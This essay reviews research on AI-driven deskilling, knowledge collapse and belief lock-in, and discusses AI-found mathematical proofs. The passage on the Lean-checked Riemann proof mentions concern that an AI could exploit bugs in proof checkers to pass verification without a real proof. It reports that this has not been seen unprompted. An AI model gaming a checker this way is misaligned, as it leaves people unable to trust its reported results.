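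The study did not randomise patients between the before and after periods, so the two groups may have differed. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, which should have pushed the rate up, so this difference strengthens the finding, if anything. Zhou worries about unmeasured differences and notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

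The Polish doctors' results describe their performance without the software while they were still using it in other colonoscopies, so they can't show what happens after doctors stop using it altogether.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, that share rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their share in the last phase was no different from the first. The six experienced doctors stayed at about 27 to 28 percent throughout.

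This is the most reassuring result so far, but it does not show whether the doctors' skill fell and came back or never fell, because the researchers did not test them unaided during the phase with AI. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into their careers by the last phase, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

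Even so, a permanent loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, though the two studies used different measures and different software. The statistical range for the lasting change in the Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp ran from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, while the Polish study estimated a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade after doctors stop using AI.

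A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors can improve a lot in three years for other reasons.

### Pilots, a ban and the missing follow-up

Airline pilots have worked with automation far longer than anyone has used language models. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually switched off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map, working out what to do next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. This fits a 1998 review of studies on unpractised skills, in which Winfred Arthur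 and colleagues found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. That is sensible advice for restoring manual flying skills. But if Casner's results are right, pilots would also need to practice navigating and diagnosing faults without help, and flying by hand with the map switched on gives them little of that practice. These pilots had also learned to fly before they came to depend on automation, so their experience is useful evidence about deskilling but a poor guide to people who have had AI from the start.

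Bans on AI tools should also provide evidence about whether reasoning skill returns. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what Italian programmers then posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their first analysis found that output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But Italians also turned to tools for bypassing internet blocks, so some programmers' output may have recovered because they regained access to ChatGPT. A later analysis with more data found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got slower at routine work.

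Neither analysis measured skill. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so hardly anyone had used it long enough to lose much skill. A month-long ban today would reveal far more about dependence, but it would also do far more harm.

The recovery test requires people who have reasoned with a language model for years to stop for several months and be tested at intervals during that time. None of these studies did this. Liu and colleagues ask for long studies of this general kind. One difficulty is that the people who depend most on AI are the least likely to volunteer to go without it.

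### Pupils who never learn the skill

Failure to learn is easier to study, because schools test pupils anyway. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, whose instructions were meant to protect learning.

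An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that, during practice, the GPT Base group did 48 percent better than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor group did 127 percent better. In the exam that followed, without AI, the GPT Base group did 17 percent worse than pupils who had never had access to it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented that loss, but they did not produce a gain in the exam similar to the one in practice. The practice scores alone were therefore a poor guide to how well either group would do without AI.

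The exam came too soon after the practice to measure lasting effects. In a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui, students who had used ChatGPT for learning remembered significantly less 45 days later than students who had learned without it, as Caosun and Aral (2026) note in *The Augmentation Trap*. The effect on what they learned clearly outlasted the session, but this doesn't show that they couldn't have learned the material afterwards.

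Two larger trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026, and both found gains, but of very different sizes. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reported the larger gain, in a trial of 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Their test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others', enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a range from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

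*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics used the practice site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and questions instead of answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI.

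The trials differed in who decided whether pupils used the tutor, and for what. In Sierra Leone the teacher decided. She introduced the goals, gave pairs of pupils starting questions to work on with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. Pupils looked for a direct answer in only 5 percent of their conversations. In Tennessee pupils could open the tutor with one click, but most used it too little for it to do much good or harm. The typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 percent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

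The comparison groups also differed. Pupils in the Tennessee control group often had other mathematics software, whereas those in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the Sierra Leone result reflects the combined effect of devices, pair work, planned lessons and AI. Google was testing its own product, though an outside company set and ran the tests. Pupils were tested almost immediately, as lessons ended on 5 December 2025 and data collection was over by 10 December, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Nobody has yet reported whether those pupils kept their lead.

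### Design that makes people practise

Pupils ignored Khanmigo, an AI tutor that followed the simple rule of never giving learners the answer. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students studied for an exam with prize money. Some had no AI, some could use an AI tutor only after reading alone for a while, and some could use it from the start. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and the students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first, which supporters of Khanmigo's rule would not expect.

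These students had a reason to learn, since they knew an exam was coming and that it paid. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whatever they answered. This difference in incentives may explain more of the disagreement than any feature of the software, because whether people use a chatbot to understand something or just to finish depends on which they want.

When people mostly want to finish a task, it helps to build the thinking into it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested practice in which pupils aimed for three correct answers in a row. This alone did not improve their results on a later test. The most encouraging results came when AI help was part of the routine, so that a mistake led to an explanation and then another attempt, but even these gains were only marginally significant.

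For office work, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends prompting people at the start of a task, while they set goals and divide up the work. It cites studies of programmers and students in which those who handed all the work to AI lost understanding, while some other ways of using AI preserved learning. It also warns that workers may not notice they are offloading, so good intentions can't be relied on to prevent it.

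### The augmentation trap

Even someone who sees the loss coming may have good reason to accept it. Caosun and Aral show why with a model of one worker. Let *S* be her skill, which is also her output without AI, on a scale where her full potential is 1. Let *u* be the share of her work in which she uses AI. Then:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

dS/dt = κ(1 − u) − κS

The first part of the output equation is the work she does herself. The second is what AI adds, where α is the part that doesn't depend on her skill, β measures how much her skill makes the AI more useful, and γ reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. In the other equation, she learns from unaided work and forgets without it, at speed κ. If she keeps *u* constant, her skill settles at 1 − *u*, so a worker who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

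In their basic illustration, β and γ are 1, κ is 0.3 a year, and a worker values next year's output about 10 percent less than this year's. If α is 1, her best choice is to use AI for an eighth of her work. Her output immediately rises by 11 percent, but then her skill declines, and after about seven years she produces less than she did before she had AI. In the long run, her output stays permanently about 1.6 percent below its original level. She foresaw all this, and her choice was still right given how she values future output, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. If α were above 1.25, her long-run output would also be higher than before she had AI, and if α were below 0.75, she wouldn't use AI.

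Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for a worse outcome, in which the worker's whole career is worth less to her than it would have been without AI. This happens only when somebody else decides how much she uses AI, since she could always choose to use none. In another of their examples, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI for 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning for ten years would choose 14 percent. The manager chooses more because he gets the gains and leaves before the worker's skill is gone.

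Their most worrying case is when AI helps beginners more than experts. Beginners then use it heavily, learn less, and need it more, while experts use it little and keep improving. In one example, anyone who starts below a third of their potential ends up with no skill, and everyone who starts above that reaches their full potential. A company that gives the same tool to all its staff could be left with excellent senior people and nobody to replace them.

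Caosun and Aral call this divergence permanent, but in their model it lasts only as long as the worker keeps using AI. If she stops, her skill recovers by itself under the second equation, and she regains half of what she lost in 2.3 years. That figure comes from the assumed value of κ, not from observing people recover. In a trade where skill builds three times as slowly, it would take about seven years, and few employers would wait that long. In Battu's model, by contrast, a weakened ability is disproportionately hard to rebuild. No data yet favour either model.

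Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill, which the Sierra Leone lessons contradict, and they leave out any new skills that people gain from working with AI. They admit both limits. Their practical advice doesn't depend much on the model's details. Because output rises at first whether or not a worker is in trouble, they advise employers to sometimes test people without AI and ask them to explain their reasoning. They also suggest tying managers' bonuses to what their staff can do several years later, and having trainee lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. Fischer and colleagues' result is a reason to test that last idea before making it a rule, though their students were learning from a text and not practising a trade.

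### If the tool is always there

Many people would reply that losing a skill is harmless if the tool that replaced it is always available. The record of calculators supports them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ellington's review and an older review of 79 studies, and reports that calculators improved pupils' skills in both. It leaves open whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

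The reply is right for many skills. A man who understands his bad knee because a chatbot explained the research to him has lost nothing by being unable to read the journals himself. Outages and price rises are a nuisance, but people can prepare for them, such as by keeping a second system. The reply is weakest where the tool makes mistakes that somebody has to catch.

The skill needed to check an AI's answer varies from task to task. Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A computer can check a formal proof that none of its users could have written, and a shopkeeper who has forgotten long division can still see that a bill of £4,000 for a loaf is wrong. Colonoscopy software is harder to check. If it draws a box around a harmless fold, the doctor at least has something to look at, but if it misses an adenoma, the screen shows nothing unusual, and only a doctor who can find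 adenomas without the software will notice.

Programming is an intermediate case. Automatic tests catch many errors, but Caosun and Aral expect a novice to accept code that an experienced programmer would reject. A Brookings essay argues more generally that today's experts direct AI well because they spent their careers learning what a good answer looks like, and that AI now lets beginners avoid the work that taught them. This is more a prediction than a finding, but it fits the results for Casner's pilots, who had trouble with the kind of thinking people need when the automation they supervise fails.

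A defender of the tool could answer that human supervision is overrated. Caosun and Aral cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI made worse decisions than the better of the two did alone. If software finds adenomas better than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than good, and the decline of her skill matters little.

But somebody has to establish that the software is better, and keep checking as the patients and the software change. Laboratory results can show whether a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but not how many adenomas everyone missed. A hospital can find that out only through a second examination by someone who can find what the software didn't, or through years of records on who later got cancer. So most doctors could perhaps lose the skill safely, provided that enough others keep it. But keeping it takes time and money, and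 every hospital has an incentive to save both by leaving the job to other hospitals.

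## Loss of shared human knowledge

A hospital can let its doctors' skills lapse as long as other hospitals maintain theirs. Shared knowledge similarly depends on other people continuing to contribute to it. Most of what a physiotherapist knows about knees came from people who worked it out on their own patients and then taught it or wrote it down. If AI tells every physiotherapist what to do with every patient, this year's patients may do better, while the next generation of physiotherapists has less to learn from.

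*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how AI could lead to the loss of shared human knowledge. The model quickly became famous, partly because Daron Acemoglu had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) complain that within days people on social media had reduced it to a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. The result holds only under certain conditions, and most of the argument is about whether the real world meets them.

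The phrase "knowledge collapse" is older than the model of Acemoglu and his co-authors, in which the community's general knowledge vanishes. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) used it for a narrowing of what people know, caused by language models' tendency towards typical answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports evidence of such a narrowing, with people encountering a much smaller range of knowledge through chatbots than through a basic web search.

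### Effort that also teaches other people

Suppose a physiotherapist has a patient whose new knee still hurts after three months. She needs general knowledge, such as how long the tissue usually takes to heal, and personal knowledge, such as the fact that this patient gave up his exercises after a week. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more with the other. In the model, personal knowledge is worth nothing alone, because someone who knows nothing about knees can't use the fact about the exercises.

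When a clinician works hard on a patient's knee problem, she learns things that help that patient and also a little about knees in general. The general knowledge mostly helps people who will treat other patients later, and nobody pays her for it. So even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for everyone.

Suppose an AI agent reads the records of a patient with a knee problem and recommends a treatment. The doctor then has less reason to work on the case herself, so she doesn't learn the little bit about knees that it would have taught her. If general knowledge declines as a result, the details of any one case become less useful, which discourages effort further.

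The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of people's estimates, so high precision means small errors. In slightly simplified notation, the community's stock of general knowledge changes from *X* in one period to *X′* in the next:

1/X′ = 1/(X + m·e) + d

Here *e* is each person's effort, and *m* is the general knowledge the community gains per unit of effort, which grows with the number of people who pool what they learn. The last term, *d*, is the rate at which the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date, as when surgeons switch to a new kind of implant.

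People choose their effort so that a little more would cost exactly what it was worth to them:

Δ·G(X)·k·g(s + k·e + τ) = e^(α−1)

The right side is the burden of a little more effort, and α sets how steeply that burden rises. On the left, Δ is the extra gain from getting both the general and the personal part of a decision right. *G(X)* is the chance that the general part is close enough to the truth. For any precision *p*, *G(p)* = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sum in brackets is the precision of the physiotherapist's personal knowledge, which combines what she has before she starts (*s*), what her own effort adds (*k·e*) and what the AI's advice adds (τ). The function *g* is the slope of *G*. Because *G* flattens as precision rises, she gains less from her own effort when the AI's advice is better.

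Whether a nearly empty stock can recover depends on α. When *X* is close to zero, the stock loses about *d·X²* per period, so maintaining it takes effort proportional to *X²*. People supply effort proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α − 1 is below 1/4, that power is greater than 2, so as *X* falls, effort falls faster than the amount needed to maintain the stock. Collapse is then locally stable, and the gains from a modest burst of new learning would fade. If α − 1 is above 1/4, any stock greater than zero grows back to a single stable level. More accurate AI also lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy rises without limit.

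### A community with invented numbers

An imaginary community illustrates how the trap works. The numbers come from solving the equations for this community, not from data or from the paper. In this example, α is 1.2, Δ and *s* are 1, *k* and *m* are 10, *d* is 0.1, and general knowledge alone is worth nothing.

| AI precision (τ) | Stock settles at | Stock too low to recover | Decisions right in the long run | Value after the cost of effort |
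|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | below 0.00000014 | 82% | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 2.60 | below 0.00004 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | below 0.026 | 69% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 | any | 0% | 0 |

When AI with a precision of 1.5 first arrives, the community still has its old stock of shared knowledge, at 3.17. People cut their effort by three quarters, and the share of decisions they get right rises from 82 to 84 percent. Anyone who evaluated the technology at that point would call it a success. The stock of knowledge then falls to 1.41, and the share of correct decisions falls to 69 percent.

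The tipping point is at a precision of about 1.78. The stock still settles at around 0.5 just below that point, but falls to zero from any starting level just above it.

The community also shows hysteresis. Suppose AI precision rises to 3 for a while and then returns to 1.5. If the stock is still above 0.026, it climbs back to 1.41, but if it has fallen below 0.026, it keeps falling, even though the community previously sustained a stock of 1.41 at the same AI precision.

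At precision 3, the stock of shared knowledge falls slowly, taking about 385 periods to drop from 1.41 to 0.026. A period is one round of learning and deciding, with no particular length. If the community then gave up AI advice entirely, the stock would be back above 2 within six periods. The community could even wait tens of millions of periods before giving up the advice, and the stock would still recover. An authority that can stop the advice altogether therefore faces hardly any point of no return, but an authority that can only bring its precision back down to 1.5 does face one.

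That quick recovery is hard to believe because the model assumes people can learn as well as ever as soon as learning is worthwhile. Unlike people in Battu's model, they never lose the skill of learning or run out of teachers, so the hysteresis comes entirely from incentives. Recovery would take much longer if a generation had never learned to examine a knee.

### A temporary halt, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues consider how a regulator could add noise to AI advice, and arrive at a two-stage policy. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then allows it up to the accuracy that makes people best off in the long run, about 0.65 in their example. The MIT Stone Center, their publisher, calls this accuracy the "sweet spot". A community that already has enough general knowledge can skip the first stage, and one whose AI is still below the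 sweet spot needs no cap.

The proof compares policies by average welfare over an endless future, so any harm to patients who get worse advice during a halt of finite length does not affect the result. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that the cap is politically possible, since no developer wants to make its own product worse and no government could easily verify that foreign developers had done so. They think limits within single professions are more realistic. People would probably also accept a medical AI that withheld its conclusion, as some AI tutors do, more readily than one that was deliberately wrong.

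The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model, this always makes people better off and raises the AI accuracy a community can tolerate. But that limit grows only with the logarithm of the pooling. With α at 1.2, a very large community that pooled knowledge ten times as well could tolerate roughly 0.9 more AI precision. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, doubts that markets will pay for better pooling, because they reward private prediction and neglect checking and replication. He wants universities and public agencies to take on that work.

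AI might do some of the pooling itself, although *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, shows that it can also do this badly. In an extension of the collapse model, AI that gives better advice also pools knowledge better, but knowledge still vanishes as AI improves unless pooling improves very fast. With α at 1.2, pooling would have to increase about twelvefold for each extra unit of AI precision to prevent this.

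A further extension adds synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. If AI adds some general knowledge in every period, the stock of general knowledge can no longer fall to zero, and the collapse trap becomes a state of low but positive knowledge. In the example, people without AI add about 1.47 to the stock per period. If an AI with a precision of 3 adds just 0.1 per period, the stock settles near 0.96 and people get 64 percent of decisions right. If the AI adds about 0.58, or two fifths of the old human contribution, people get 82 percent right, as many as before AI, while making almost no effort.

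### How sharply people would stop learning

The condition that α − 1 is below 1/4 is a strong claim about people, because it means that if the benefit of a little more effort halves, they cut their effort by more than fifteen sixteenths. A trainee who studied for sixteen hours a week would drop to less than one. Someone who only wanted answers might do that, but a trainee with a licensing exam coming up seems less likely to.

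Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how strongly people respond, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the most important thing to measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because their licences, reputations and legal liability depend on it, and they expect people to cut back much more where nobody monitors them. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that compulsory medical training makes effort less responsive. The trap is therefore more plausible for household finance or amateur programming than for surgery. The milder loss, in which better AI leaves a smaller stock of shared knowledge, doesn't depend on the condition.

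Everyone in the model is also alike and makes decisions for a single period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that real communities have overlapping generations. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argued that humans evolved long lives because women past childbearing age helped to feed and raise their grandchildren. Robbins argues that experienced people in a profession have a similar role. They teach and correct others because it is their job or because they care about the result, so AI advice on single cases gives them no reason to stop. Mathematically, their teaching has the same effect as synthetic data. It adds an amount of knowledge that doesn't shrink when novices make less effort, so shared knowledge can no longer stay at zero.

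Robbins is right about the mathematics. But a physiotherapist with forty years' experience was once a novice who learned because she had to. If today's novices don't learn, the supply of experienced people will last about one career. That is still valuable time. Robbins proposes using it to fund posts in which senior practitioners would audit AI output in their own field and improve the field's standards based on the errors they find. Such posts might also give younger people a reason to become experts.

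Another objection is that people don't learn only to make better decisions. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, by neosimbionte, lists curiosity, vanity, boredom, craft and rebellion among the other motives. These motives are real, and hobbyists keep Latin and steam engines alive with very little practical reward. But hobbyists choose what they enjoy, and few people study drainage regulations for pleasure. Curiosity makes it unlikely that a community's shared knowledge would fall to exactly zero, but the community could still have gaps in subjects that few people enjoy.

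The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related problem in 1988. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so copiers spread until so few people are still finding things out that copying works no better than learning alone. The average person is then no better off than before. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), researchers who added AI to Rogers' model found the same paradox, but it disappeared when people could override the AI and relearn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. This would be a much easier remedy than a national halt, but people would have to notice the failure, which is easy when a computer program crashes and hard when colonoscopy software misses a growth.

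### A proof that nobody had read

The baseline model assumes that AI creates no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures biologists everywhere can use. The mathematics of 2026 contradicts the assumption even more plainly. But Acemoglu and colleagues had already named formal proof checking, in their discussion of synthetic data, as a field where AI can produce something really new.

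On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

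Andrew Sutherland (2026), one of the people who checked it, ran all 175,187 modules of the code through Lean's core without a single rejection (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The use of several checkers was deliberate. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that it might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had never seen an AI do this without being told to try. Even so, he had just written a new checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

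So the hypothesis is true, and the evidence for it is better than for most theorems that humans have proved by hand. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge published no paper that people could read. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he had been joking and gave the real figure as about 60,000.

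Even Alpöge doesn't think the proof needs to be so long. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," he wrote, Landymore reports. A much shorter version could be easier to follow, but someone would have to produce it first.

### When a proved result becomes human knowledge

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved after the Lean community had certified a proof of it. The definition seems too strict, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for whether a number is prime that was guaranteed to be both fast and correct only if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so programmers can now rely on Miller's guarantee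 even if they know nothing about the proof.

In the collapse model, too, general knowledge is the precision of people's beliefs, so a certified theorem adds to it immediately. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than confirmation that a theorem is true. They hoped its proof would contain ideas they could use on other problems, and nobody can use those ideas until someone extracts them from the code.

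The Jacobian conjecture shows how people can extract such an idea. The conjecture concerned functions that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. It held that if such a function is reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole, so two different inputs never give the same output. Fable, another Anthropic model, helped find a counterexample with three variables. The function sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with school algebra, and a short calculus argument shows that the function is reversible near every point.

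But the check doesn't show why the counterexample works. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that in this form it looked like "a massive miracle". For it to work, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, while a general polynomial of that size has only 120 to adjust. Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation. As an exercise in what he calls digestion, Tao rewrote that explanation with less specialised machinery and as few coincidences as he could manage, though some remarkable ones remained. He got less far with a different counterexample, in the analysis of signals, and titled his post about it, two weeks later, *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*.

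A reasonable standard is the relearning test, which a result passes if mathematicians could still explain the argument to a student and use its ideas on something else if the AI companies switched off their models tomorrow. The Jacobian counterexample passes. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would have a true statement and a very long certificate, from which they might eventually recover the ideas. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects this recovery to take years.

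Some human proofs barely pass the same test. The classification of finite simple groups took mathematicians several decades and fills more than ten thousand journal pages. The few people who understand it well have been writing a shorter version, partly because they are getting old. Proofs that almost nobody understands existed before AI, but AI can now produce them much faster. Torres reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt each.

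Digestion therefore becomes the scarce part, and it is the kind of effort the collapse model describes. A clear public explanation helps everyone who reads it but brings its writer fairly little reward. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao asked mathematicians to put less weight on being first to a proof and more on exposition, refereeing and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Without such a change, a mathematician who can have an AI explain a proof to her in private has even less reason to write an explanation for others. AI could also counteract this by helping her write it.

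Mathematics is thus a counterexample to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but it is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof in hours. No existing program can check a claim about how knees heal, which has to be tested in a trial with several hundred patients over perhaps five years.

### Fewer questions and more papers

The best evidence that people are sharing less knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask one another questions in public. A 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where ChatGPT was less useful or harder to get. Kallel and El Louadi report that activity has kept falling since. The 2024 study also found that experienced and inexperienced users cut back alike, which suggests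 that the site lost more than beginners' repeated questions, whose disappearance would matter little.

Wikipedia shows a similar pattern. Liang Lyu and colleagues, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, found in 2025 that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both sites still have their old pages, but pages about programming go out of date quickly. An excellent answer about the software of 2021 may be useless in 2026.

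For decades, by contrast, researchers have posted more and more papers on arXiv, a server for sharing work before journal review, and AI now makes papers quicker to write. The danger is that readers will no longer be able to sort what is worth knowing from the rest. In the model's terms, that would be worse pooling rather than less effort.

None of this shows a collapse. Kallel and El Louadi propose a sharper test. Where people have stopped sharing what they learn, AI advice should get worse in time, because AI developers train on what people share. This prediction comes from their own version of the model, since the AI's accuracy is fixed in the original equations. Programming ought to show the effect first, but AI has become far better at programming since 2022. It may be too early to see the effect. Developers can also train AI on code that has passed automatic tests, which works like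 synthetic data and may prevent the effect from ever appearing.

The programmers who left Stack Overflow may also be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats. Kallel and El Louadi think no single public website can show whether knowledge is disappearing or has only moved, and they suggest agreements that would give researchers data from private channels. The company that runs a chatbot has records of these chats and can learn from a million of them, but the next programmer with the same bug can't read them, as they could have on Stack Overflow.

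## How beliefs could become entrenched

Feedback loops between people and AI can make one opinion look like independent agreement. For example, a patient might check a chatbot's answer against a forum where other patients have repeated what the chatbot told them. Developers make the same mistake if they treat the patient's approval of the answer as independent evidence that it was right, since he may have got that opinion from an earlier model.

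*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that resist contrary evidence. This could happen without anyone intending it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The model has *N* agents, one AI and the rest people, all trying to estimate a number, such as the average recovery time in weeks after a knee replacement. In every round, each person gets a new piece of evidence, such as how long a neighbour took to recover. Each person has a private estimate, which is the average of their own evidence, and an overall belief, which also takes the AI's view into account.

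A table of numbers, the trust matrix, records how much each agent counts every other agent's stated confidence. Zero means ignoring it, 1 means counting it like one's own, and anything between is a discount. In the case that matters here, people don't talk to one another. The AI's training gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. If *q* is confidence, measured as precision, and *p* is the precision of a person's own evidence, then in each round:

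q(person) = p + λ₂ · q(AI)

q(AI) = λ₁ · (N − 1) · q(person)

The right-hand sides use the AI's and people's confidence from the previous round. Everyone's belief is an average of the available views, weighted by these confidences.

The first equation mistakenly adds the AI's confidence to the person's own as if the two came from separate evidence, although the AI's view already includes the person's. Each time a person's confidence passes to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. This repeated confidence fades if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Real evidence comes in only at a steady rate, so when the factor is above 1, evidence soon has almost no influence.

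With 100 users and one AI, everyone converges on the truth if mutual trust is 0.09 (100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81), but everyone becomes certain of a wrong number if it is 0.11 (100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21).

The theorem is that above the threshold, people's overall beliefs have zero chance of settling on exactly the right value, and at or below it they are certain to do so. The paper's printed statement refers to private estimates instead, which must be a slip. The proof is about overall beliefs, and private estimates approach the truth whatever the AI does, because they average more and more independent evidence.

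### How wrong, and for how long

"Wrong" in this theorem can mean very slightly wrong. In the community with a trust of 0.11, if only the people collect evidence, they have 10,000 pieces between them after 100 rounds. According to the equations, each person is then as confident as if they had about 756,000 pieces, but their belief is about as accurate as an average of 2,100, because the loop gives most of the weight to early evidence. If a single piece of evidence is typically four weeks off, the community is typically less than a day off. Even if people and AI trusted each other fully, the error would be only two or three days.

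The danger is that the community has stopped learning. In the model, evidence is never biased and the true answer never changes, but neither is true of real knee surgery. If surgeons adopted a much better implant in round 101, the community's belief would move less than 0.01% of the way to the new recovery time, no matter how many neighbours were walking after a month. An early bias that everyone shared would last in the same way.

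Whether the error is permanent depends on how trust changes. An appendix extends the theorem to trust that changes over time, but it proves lock-in only if trust changes slowly and always stays above the threshold by some margin. If trust falls below the threshold, the paper's equations imply that the error fades. If trust in the example drops from 0.11 to 0.09 after 100 rounds, the inflated confidence then shrinks by 19 percent every two rounds, and people's real evidence outweighs it after about 65 more rounds.

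So these beliefs pass the recovery test, though slowly. They may still fail the recognition test, because someone who feels so certain has little reason to trust his source less. We can't tell from the model whether they do, because it doesn't explain why people come to trust a source more or less.

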